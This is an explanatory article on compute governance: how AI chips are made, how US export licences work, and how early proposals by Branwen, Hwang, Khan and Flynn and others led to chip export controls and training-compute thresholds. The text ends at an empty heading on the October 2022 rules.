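# Early compute-governance proposals and what became of them in export controls and training thresholds

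## What compute is, how AI chips are made and how export licences work

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", used to build and run it. Between 2012 and 2021 a few writers proposed that governments adopt it, arguing that chips are physical objects that only a small number of companies can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China, and American and European authorities have attached legal duties to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. These rules resemble the earlier proposals, but how far they carry them out, and how well they have worked, depends on technical and legal details, beginning with what compute is, who makes the hardware and what an export licence requires.

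### Training, inference and the units of compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make an AI system, and skilled people to supply all three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey by nineteen authors from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI, follows this usual list. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers run a batch of data through the network, measure how far the output is from the wanted result, shift each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous body of text or images. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times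 the developer reuses that data.

Inference means running the trained model to get answers, without changing its weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a company may run many copies of the model at once for millions of users, so the total can become large. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, which makes it hard to write a rule that permits one and restricts the other.

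Those chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012, because drawing images and training networks both consist of many simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. An "AI chip" now means a high-end data-centre processor built for this arithmetic.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer used to train it. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. The two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

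Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second at its peak. The US export rules allow a rough check of that figure because they rate chips by trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, equates a total rating of 12 million with about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 per chip, or 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

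Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer has 30,000 H100s and gets 40% of their peak speed out of them:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

The figure of 10^26 FLOP recurs in American rules on AI. With 15,000 chips, a developer would reach that total in about 193 days. Export controls on chips therefore make compute slower and more expensive to accumulate, but they do not cap the total. A training-compute threshold applies to the total, whatever hardware is used. A developer who cannot buy good chips can still cross 10^26 FLOP with worse ones, but doing so takes more time, electricity and engineering.

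### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design file, and Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates chip design. Its strongest American rival is AMD. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China at the time. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the platform programmers use to write software for its chips. Customers who switch to another company's chips have to solve many problems themselves that CUDA already solves for free.

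Chip designers need specialized software, called electronic design automation, to lay out circuits with tens of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics led that market in 2022. All three had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though the German company Siemens owned Mentor.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For its leading AI chips, this has mainly been Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Very few companies can make these chips, because their transistors, the tiny switches that perform the calculations, are so small. Smaller transistors make a chip faster and cheaper to run. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers that could make, or planned to make, transistors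 of 180 nanometres or smaller, the standard of 1999. They counted only three at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced size. TSMC and Samsung of South Korea were already producing at that size, while Intel was still some years away. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion.

China's best chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had just begun making small numbers of 14-nanometre chips when Khan and Flynn wrote. According to CSIS, SMIC started mass-producing chips of that size in 2022, eight years after Intel.

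Lithography is the hardest stage of fabrication to copy. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon disc coated with light-sensitive material, and the factory repeats this step, along with other treatments, to build up the chip in layers. Shorter wavelengths of light give finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and in 2020 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made them. Khan and Flynn estimate that the EUV equipment for a single factory could cost more than a billion dollars.

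American and Japanese suppliers are strong in the other machines, which deposit material, etch it away or inspect the result. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, compared with about 2% for China. These figures are six years old, so they describe the market when the proposals were taking shape better than they describe it today.

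After fabrication, a manufacturer packages the processor by mounting it beside its memory. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips joined to the processor by very short, dense connections. SK Hynix of South Korea has led the HBM market, ahead of Samsung and the American firm Micron. TSMC has been Nvidia's main supplier of packaging. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* described HBM as critical for AI.

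In the final step, data-centre operators install the packaged chips in servers, connect thousands of them through fast networks, and supply electricity and cooling. The largest operators are also American. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Many customers rent time on chips instead of owning them, and those chips may be in another country. The early export rules dealt with shipments of hardware and largely didn't restrict this kind of rental.

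### How an export licence works

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending something abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS acts mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to change its rules without advance notice or public comment. For example, one revision of its chip policy took effect on 15 January 2026, the same day that the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, published it.

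Export licensing starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical features and gives each class a code. In October 2022 BIS added codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and set a performance threshold to separate them from ordinary processors.

Whether a seller needs a licence for a listed item depends on its destination, recipient and intended use, so the same chip may need a licence for Shanghai but not for London. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a standing exception. BIS can also approve a trusted recipient in advance as a "validated end user", so the exporter doesn't have to apply separately for each shipment.

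BIS keeps a second list, the Entity List, of organisations that it regards as a risk. In 2015 it added China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution that builds supercomputers. According to CSIS, the university kept building them with the forbidden Intel processors, which it bought through shell companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence, a design-software firm, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to the university between 2015 and 2021. A list of names depends on sellers knowing who is behind each purchase. The chip controls of October 2022 partly avoided this problem by covering every buyer in China, civilian or military, including American companies with data centres there.

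The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a special reason to approve it. A presumption of approval reverses that burden. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh the application without leaning either way. The 2022 chip rule came with a presumption of denial for China, which CSIS described as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. That fairly describes how the rule operated, but BIS clarified in October 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases.

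The presumption also affects whether companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. In the paperwork section of its Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that the change would add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success.

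The leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so export rules that covered only goods leaving American ports would have little effect. BIS extends its authority to goods made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made product can fall under US export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that plant, is itself a product of American technology.

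Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. Even if the chip never enters the United States, US rules can apply because the foundry uses machines built with American technology. If the chip's performance puts it in a controlled class and the foundry knows it is bound for China, the chip falls under those rules and the foundry needs a licence from BIS. The rule for advanced chips also covers deliveries elsewhere to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Using American machines does not by itself create a licence requirement, so a foundry making a simple chip for a washing machine would not need to apply under this provision.

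BIS had already used a version of the rule in 2020 against chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The rule can reach advanced chips wherever they are made because, as the law-journal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* observes, all high-end chips have some American connection, direct or indirect. A foreign foundry also has a strong reason to comply, because it could otherwise lose the American equipment, spare parts and on-site engineers it needs to keep production going.

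Other countries' export laws also apply. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship lithography machines from the Netherlands. Before the American chip controls existed, it had declined to renew the company's licence to send an EUV machine to China. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their equipment controls closer to its own, but differences remain.

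### Principal dates

A US export rule can be announced, published and put into effect on different dates. BIS announced its first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022, and the official text appeared six days later. The first major revision, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), came out on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a plan for licensing chips worldwide. BIS announced its rescission that May and did not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS released the new rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

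The table gives the announcement date for the 2022 controls and the official publication date for later BIS rules. Its first two entries are an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen and a paper by the researcher Tim Hwang.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Gwern Branwen, "Slowing Moore's Law" |
| 2018 | Tim Hwang, "Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence" |
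| April 2020 | Khan and Flynn on chipmaking equipment |
| 7 October 2022 | First BIS controls on AI chips |
| 25 October 2023 | Revised BIS chip controls |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the EU AI Act |
| 5 December 2024 | BIS controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 |
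| 29 September 2025 | Signing of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS rule on licences for H200-class chips |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips |

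## Choosing what to govern: the argument for compute before 2022

Governments could try to regulate AI through any of its inputs, or wait and regulate the finished systems. The case for regulating compute took shape over about ten years. Some of its supporters hoped to delay a technology they thought dangerous. Others wanted outsiders to be able to check what AI companies were doing, and still others wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

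### The texts, 2009 to 2021

Anthony Berglas made an early, blunt version of the proposal in a paper he first released in 2009. He argued that a few clever programmers anywhere might write an intelligent program, but nobody can build a fast processor in a garage. He therefore proposed a ban on making faster computers, citing the controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent. He later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

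Gwern Branwen independently identified the same weak point. His essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) is about the steady growth in computing power per dollar since the middle of the twentieth century. His main concern was brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks as the original did. Estimates of the computing speed required ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs. An AI designed from scratch might need as much, or far less if its designers found efficient algorithms. Slower hardware would therefore delay emulation more than designed AI and make it more likely that designed AI came first, which some people who distrusted emulations wanted.

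The later case for governing compute depends on the premise that AI would need enormous hardware. The essay leaves that question open, so it is not quite a plan for slowing AI.

The lasting contribution of Branwen's argument is its analysis of chip factories. He counted fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's chip manufacturing, and cited figures showing 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre size but only five at 20 to 22 nanometres. He argued that economies of scale would keep manufacturers from escaping regulation by moving production to smaller, scattered plants. Even if they succeeded, small plants would make more expensive chips, which would slow progress. He also cited accidents to show how little slack the industry has. In 2010, a power interruption of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory factory cut world output of that kind of memory by 7.5% for the quarter.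 After floods hit Thailand's hard-drive factories in 2011, prices took about two years to return to their earlier level.

Branwen thought only states could use this leverage. He dismissed terrorism as ineffective and predicted with near certainty that no country would bomb chip factories to delay AI. He had global regulation in mind, but doubted that China would join because its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international agreements. He also declined to argue that anyone should use the leverage. He wrote that slower growth also causes deaths, and that justifying them would take a very solid argument, which he said he could not make.

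*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) extended the argument to present-day AI. Hwang criticised policy reports for treating computing power as a mere trigger of progress. A 2016 White House report, for instance, mentioned it in passing as one of three enabling factors. He argued that hardware also shapes who controls AI and who benefits from it. Compared with software and data, he wrote, hardware production is more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to evade regulation. He named export controls, trade policy, industrial subsidies and technical standards among the tools governments would use. Hwang offered hardware as a supplement to voluntary ethical principles, the main form of AI governance in 2018, because those principles would get harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology.

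The same year, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's post "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012, or growing more than tenfold a year. That rate applies only to the period they studied, and later data on a wider set of notable models give a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Both rates were far faster than Moore's law, which suggested that compute was becoming what separated leading developers from the rest.

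*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and 57 others, argued that AI companies should make claims that outsiders could check, for example about privacy or safety. Three of its ten recommendations concerned hardware: industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, at least one AI laboratory should measure the compute used in a single project in great detail, and governments should fund more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims. None of these would restrict access to chips, and the last would spread compute more widely. The paper also singled out cloud providers because each rents computing to many customers and can set conditions for all of them.

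National-security writers took up compute the same year. In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, Buchanan (2020) presented the familiar trio of data, algorithms and compute as a framework for policy. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the paper, complained, as Hwang had, that policymakers paid close attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, but regarded compute as a boring commodity. *The US has artificial intelligence competition all wrong* (2020), published in Foreign Affairs, concluded that compute gave the United States and its allies a structural advantage over China. Khan and Flynn had already worked out what that might mean for exports of chipmaking machines.

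By 2021 compute was becoming a research subject of its own. Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier listed it among their ideas for AI governance research, and Lennart Heim wrote a series of posts about it, "Transformative AI and Compute".

### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

Sastry and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in February 2024, sixteen months after the first American chip controls, so their paper can't have prompted those controls. It does have a good deal of continuity with the earlier writing, though. Heim and Anderljung both co-wrote it, and ten of its nineteen authors had also co-written the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

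The argument has five premises: leading AI systems need a great deal of compute, others can detect its large-scale use, whoever holds the hardware can exclude people from it, regulators can count it, and few firms supply it. The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rated compute and the alternatives on the last four. "Talent" means the skilled people who build AI, and the final column covers the output, the trained model.

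| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and a perfect score for the favoured candidate deserves some suspicion. The ratings do show which comparisons the argument depends on.

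The argument for governing compute depends on developers needing it, since controlling an input they can do without would achieve little. According to data cited by Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the GPU computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from companies buying more chips, which they would have been unlikely to do without a return.

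Researchers describe that return with "scaling laws". In their simplest form these say that

L = a × C^−b

where L is the model's loss (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next word), C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Getting the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. The improvement is dependable but expensive, so a developer with much less compute should fall behind, other things being equal. The law predicts only the loss, however. It doesn't reliably say when a model will acquire a particular skill, dangerous or otherwise.

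Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that experts disagreed about how much large amounts of compute mattered. Sceptics can point to the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had, and their gain came from ideas. Proponents reply that compute also helps to produce ideas, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and see which designs still work at a large scale. That is plausible, but it makes compute as much an aid to talent as a substitute for it.

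A more damaging objection is that a system can be dangerous without being near the frontier. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models took, and outperformed people at its task. A comparable model for designing pathogens would fall below any limit set for large language models. Cheap changes after training can also make a model more dangerous. With one GPU and $200, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, so that it answered most harmful requests.

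Sastry and colleagues concede both cases and narrow their claim. They say compute governance suits risks from a small number of very large general models, and other risks need other tools. As algorithms improve, a given ability requires less compute each year, while the most capable models keep requiring more. Controls can then delay an ability's spread and affect who gets it first, and society has to use that delay to prepare. This position is defensible but much weaker than the 2009 hope that a ban on faster chips would stop AI development altogether.

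Data is a weaker point of control than compute, partly because developers can sometimes replace it. Hwang gave the example of AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no records of human games. Restricting access to those records would not have stopped its development, but the self-play required a great deal of computing. This substitution works only where a computer can generate realistic practice, as in board games or some robotics.

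### Finding it, withholding it and counting it

Large training runs take place in buildings that are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Algorithms and datasets leave no comparable physical evidence. Researchers leave traces such as publications and job titles, but these are weak evidence of what someone is working on now.

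Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and satellite pictures cannot show which ones are training language models. A determined government could also put chips underground or inside another industrial site, and better methods for splitting a training run between locations would remove the need for one conspicuous cluster. Proponents would therefore require cloud companies, which already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, to report large jobs. This would provide much of the missing information, but only where the companies obey the regulator, so detection would be easier at home than in a rival country.

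Hardware is also a rival good, meaning that while one user occupies a chip, another cannot. The holder can refuse a customer or cut off an intruder. Published information is different because anyone with a copy can make more. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. AI companies have become more secretive since then, and OpenAI, which described GPT-2 openly, disclosed little about GPT-4. But companies choose this secrecy for commercial reasons. It gives the state no power to restrict the information, and a theft can end it suddenly.

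This premise is weakest once a model has been trained. A developer may need thousands of chips to produce the weights, but someone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer, so withholding chips from that person comes too late. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for acting before the model exists and against relying on deployment rules alone. Most product regulation concentrates on sale and use, but they argue that regulators could not find every copy of a stolen or published AI model, and that a model might do serious damage inside the company that built it before any sale. This is a reason for some oversight of development. It also means that control over compute loses much of its value unless developers guard their weights.

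Compute's biggest advantage over talent seems to be that it is easier to measure. Chips can be counted and have a known speed and memory size, whereas citation rankings of scientists favour older researchers and vary between fields. Civil liberties also rightly limit what a government may do to control people. But Sastry and colleagues overstate the point when they describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, because establishing what chips have computed is harder than counting them. They acknowledge in the same paper that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised, and they list trustworthy verification as an open research problem. Four years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had asked for a trial of precise measurement because the lack of standards made companies' figures hard to check.

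Training compute is also only a proxy for a model's abilities, which are what regulators care about. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in their abilities, and testing abilities directly could eventually support better-targeted rules. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

### A handful of suppliers

In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. With so few producers, a regulator can track chips from the factory, or stop them there, without policing millions of sellers. Nobody could do the same with datasets or the world's computer-science graduates. The table also rates trained models "high" on concentration because only a few companies build the best ones, but the weights of those models can spread, unlike a chip factory.

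The supply of chips may not stay concentrated, and controls give excluded buyers a reason to develop other sources. Hwang warned in 2018 that control over compute might not last, mainly because anxiety about access to chips could drive research into methods that need fewer of them. Branwen cited the architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, who expected to reach parity with Intel by about 2031, and pointed out that leading chip factories in mainland China would be beyond American reach.

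Supporters of compute governance reply that building a rival supply chain would take a very long time. EUV lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a newcomer would have to reproduce several such links in the chain at once. China was also seeking its own supply chain well before October 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition. Even if both points are true, the objection still stands, because each restriction increases the incentive to build a supply chain beyond its reach. The argument for compute includes no estimate of how many more times restrictions can be used before they stop working.

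### The comparison with uranium

Several of these writers compared AI hardware with nuclear materials. Berglas stressed that the hard part of making a bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the rest is fairly easy. Branwen was encouraged that only eight states, by his count, had nuclear weapons, when early observers had expected them to spread everywhere. He concluded that a cutting-edge technology is easier to suppress than an old one. A country could build a crude bomb by matching the technology of decades earlier, but keeping up with Moore's law would require repeated doublings.

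Sastry and colleagues compared chips with uranium in more detail. Uranium ore is processed and then enriched, and the degree of enrichment separates reactor fuel from weapons material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models above or below some level of ability. Each stage is slow and costly, and inspectors can watch it. Nuclear regimes combine export controls, inspections, serial numbers and careful accounts of who holds what, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips in similar ways. The chip industry may even be easier to watch, because some steps in its supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

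The parallel between AI chips and uranium is loose. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium, because it processes data as the centrifuge processes uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. A capable AI model also has far more uses than enriched uranium, which makes suspicion harder to justify.

The nuclear comparison is weakest at the end of the process. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without needing the compute used to train it. Nuclear controls also developed over decades, in response to crises, and North Korea still got its weapons. The nuclear record is useful evidence that governments can restrain a technology by controlling a scarce physical input, but it is weak evidence about whether that restraint would survive the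 leak of a single file.

### Slowing AI, seeing it and staying ahead

The premises describe a means of control but not its purpose, so writers who agreed on all of them could still want incompatible policies.

Anyone who wants to slow dangerous AI has to restrain all the leading developers, including those in their own country. Otherwise those who are restrained fall behind and others build the technology anyway. This was the reasoning behind a moratorium and global regulation of chip factories, and it is why Branwen treated China's likely refusal as such a serious problem. Sastry and colleagues still discuss changing the overall pace of AI progress, as one of a dozen illustrative options, but do not recommend it.

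Visibility is a much less demanding aim. The proposals of Brundage and colleagues would let a company train whatever it liked, as long as others could check its claims. Measurement, reporting and chip registers serve this aim, and they work best when developers everywhere keep using hardware that the regulator can trace.

Keeping a lead over China means denying it chips while building as fast as possible at home. This is the easiest of these aims for a government to adopt alone, because it needs agreement only from the allies who make the equipment, not from China. It may also undercut the other aims. Denying chips pushes China towards its own suppliers, whose chips would not appear in any register, and a government that has justified its controls by the need to win has little reason to slow its own companies.

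Some writers have tried to connect the aims by arguing that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. The notes to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview in which Buchanan looked back on his time in the Biden administration, make the modest claim that leadership in compute gives the United States time but not safety. Whether anyone uses that time for safety is a separate decision, which export controls don't determine.

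### What the proponents conceded

Before any government tried to regulate compute, early texts already included warnings that it could concentrate economic power. Hwang expected techniques like self-play, which let compute replace data, to favour companies such as Google and Facebook that already had plenty of compute. A farm-machinery maker's records, for example, would be worth less if a technology company could simulate the tractors.

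Regulating compute could concentrate power further. Sastry and colleagues warn that an authority able to decide who may use large amounts of compute would control a resource that much of the economy depends on, and that companies might capture that authority or governments might use it against dissent. Requiring several parties to approve a risky training run would stop any one of them from acting alone, but would also give each a veto over technical progress. An attacker could gain control of a mechanism for switching chips off remotely.

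The other large concession is about privacy. Monitoring computation can expose almost anything, because people now conduct much of their lives through computers. Reports from cloud providers might reveal a customer's trade secrets, and a regulator that collected the plans of every leading AI company would be an obvious target for spies. Leaked details could help a rival catch up, which would defeat the purpose of the reporting.

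Sastry and colleagues' main proposed safeguard is to keep the rules narrow. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules confined to them would not affect ordinary computing. Renting the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run would have cost at least $100 million at the time, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. They also want the controls reserved for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, reviewed at least yearly, and open to appeal in court.

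The narrow scope depends on AI chips remaining distinct from consumer ones. If developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming processors, a regulator would have to extend the rules to ordinary buyers or leave those processors unregulated. Sastry and colleagues say governments might then need to rely more on other tools.

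## Deciding what to withhold: chipmaking equipment or finished chips

A government that wants to limit a rival's compute can withhold AI chips or the machines that make them. The main American proposals of 2020 and 2021 favoured withholding the machines so that China would keep buying advanced chips abroad, because a buyer with no other source has to accept the seller's conditions. The US export rules of October 2022 restricted both the machines and the chips.

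### Khan and Flynn's plan

When Khan and Flynn wrote in April 2020, China was trying to develop advanced chipmaking through heavy government spending, with $150 billion planned for the industry over ten years. SMIC's subsidies between 2014 and 2018 came to more than 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3% at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Most of the early money went to chip factories, and very little to Chinese companies that might eventually supply their equipment. Equipment is the largest cost of a new factory, at 80% of the total by one estimate and 57% by another.

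The factories therefore depended on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The figure of over 90% for their combined market share came from a 2016 US government report, but it seems to have remained accurate. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a report from the think tank American Compass, quotes a December 2023 Commerce Department assessment that puts the share at 90%.

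Khan and Flynn proposed that the three governments adopt a presumption of denial for any lithography machine able to make transistors of 45 nanometres or less. This would cover EUV machines, which are needed for mass production at 5 nanometres, and older argon fluoride immersion machines. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Factories used them for sizes from 45 down to 7 nanometres. Export rules already listed some of this equipment, but officials usually granted the licences, and the rules as worded did not cover the more advanced immersion machines.

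Khan and Flynn wanted the same governments to keep allowing chip sales to China for peaceful commercial use, and to block sales only to the military and the state's surveillance apparatus. They argued that a broader ban would encourage import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods by domestic ones. As long as foreign companies can sell freely in China, Chinese factories have to compete with better chips. Under a ban, Chinese buyers have to take whatever local factories can produce, and their money pays for the practice and investment those factories need to improve.

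In a note, Khan and Flynn added that chip controls might be inadvisable until strict equipment controls had limited China's chipmaking capacity. Chip controls would shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, but that protection is worth much less to a factory that cannot get the machines to expand. With capacity limited, the democracies could attach conditions to their chips without building up a competitor.

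Khan and Flynn estimated the effect of their proposed controls using two measures of chipmaking capacity. Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's capacity for processing wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, but most of that capacity was old. The second measure, "quality-adjusted" capacity, counts transistors instead of wafers, which gives more weight to advanced factories because they fit more transistors on each wafer. China had only 3% of world capacity on this measure. Khan and Flynn forecast that the controls would reduce that share to 0.2%, and China's share of wafer capacity to 10.6%.

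The forecast subtracts all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nanometres and below, on the assumption that the imported machines would gradually wear out and that Chinese firms could not maintain them without the makers' help. It gives no date for this. The supporting example was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker with a new $6 billion factory. The United States imposed strict controls on it in 2018, American and Dutch suppliers immediately withdrew their support staff, and production stopped. But Fujian Jinhua was still bringing its machines into service. The case is weak evidence that established factories would also fail, because their engineers already know the equipment.

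The forecast also leaves out foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. With these included, China had 6.1% of quality-adjusted capacity. If the controls exempted the foreign owners, that share would fall only to 3.3%.

### The recommendations of 2021

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, arranged the plan as a sequence of decisions. Governments should first slow the construction of Chinese chip factories by controlling equipment, materials such as light-sensitive coatings, and software for those factories. If that failed or proved politically impossible, they could try to hold back China's chip designers instead. They would control chips last, after one of these measures had kept China dependent on imports, and only for dangerous uses and users.

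Khan also compared possible cut-offs for the equipment controls. The second column below gives the cost of the best chips China could still make, relative to 5-nanometre chips. The third gives projected Chinese spending in 2021 on the equipment each cut-off would affect.

| Cut-off | Cost relative to 5 nm chips | Equipment spending affected | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective at first, because China already had substantial capacity |
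| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None | Effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited to matter |

Khan called 45 nanometres the boldest choice and thought 28 or 16 more sustainable. A stricter cut-off leaves China with worse chips, but it costs toolmakers more sales and covers machines that Chinese companies were already learning to build. Khan suggested that governments compensate toolmakers with research funding equal to their lost gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods). If sales were depressed for two years, this would come to about $8.2 billion for a 45-nanometre cut-off and $920 million for a 16-nanometre one.

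Controlling lithography alone would be the simplest policy, since the rest of a factory's production line is useless without the right lithography machine. But the United States doesn't make these machines, so the Dutch and Japanese would lose the sales. Khan argued that Washington could win their cooperation by restricting American equipment as well. If the Dutch still refused, the United States and Japan could concentrate on restricting other machines, such as advanced tools for etching and inspection.

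Khan argued that all the producing countries should adopt a control together or none should. If the United States imposed broad controls without its allies, Chinese customers would turn to foreign suppliers and American firms would be weakened. Khan also expected China to respond by further subsidising its own toolmakers and perhaps by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that some stages of chipmaking require.

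Khan treated AI chips separately, proposing that sellers report who bought them and how many, and that governments then restrict military buyers and any developer whose unsafe or unethical work might start a race to cut corners. This proposal came closer to governing AI itself than the 2020 plan, in which AI was one of several reasons to care about advanced chips.

Two months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, issued its final report. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), which contains the detailed recommendations, called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion lithography, in order to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In practice this proposal overlaps heavily with the one that had a cut-off of 45 nanometres. It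 sounds milder because it describes the immersion machines as capable of 16 nanometres and below, but new factories at 28 nanometres need them too.

NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, a summary of the same chapter, says openly that export controls should slow competitors' efforts to develop their own industries. The commission was much more cautious about restricting chips, warning that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would probably substantially damage the American industry. Its proposal would let companies keep selling high-end AI chips to China if they certified that buyers would not use them for human-rights abuses and reported every sale to BIS each quarter. The commissioners admitted that such end-use controls wouldn't stop a determined adversary from getting the technology.

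### The rules of 7 October 2022

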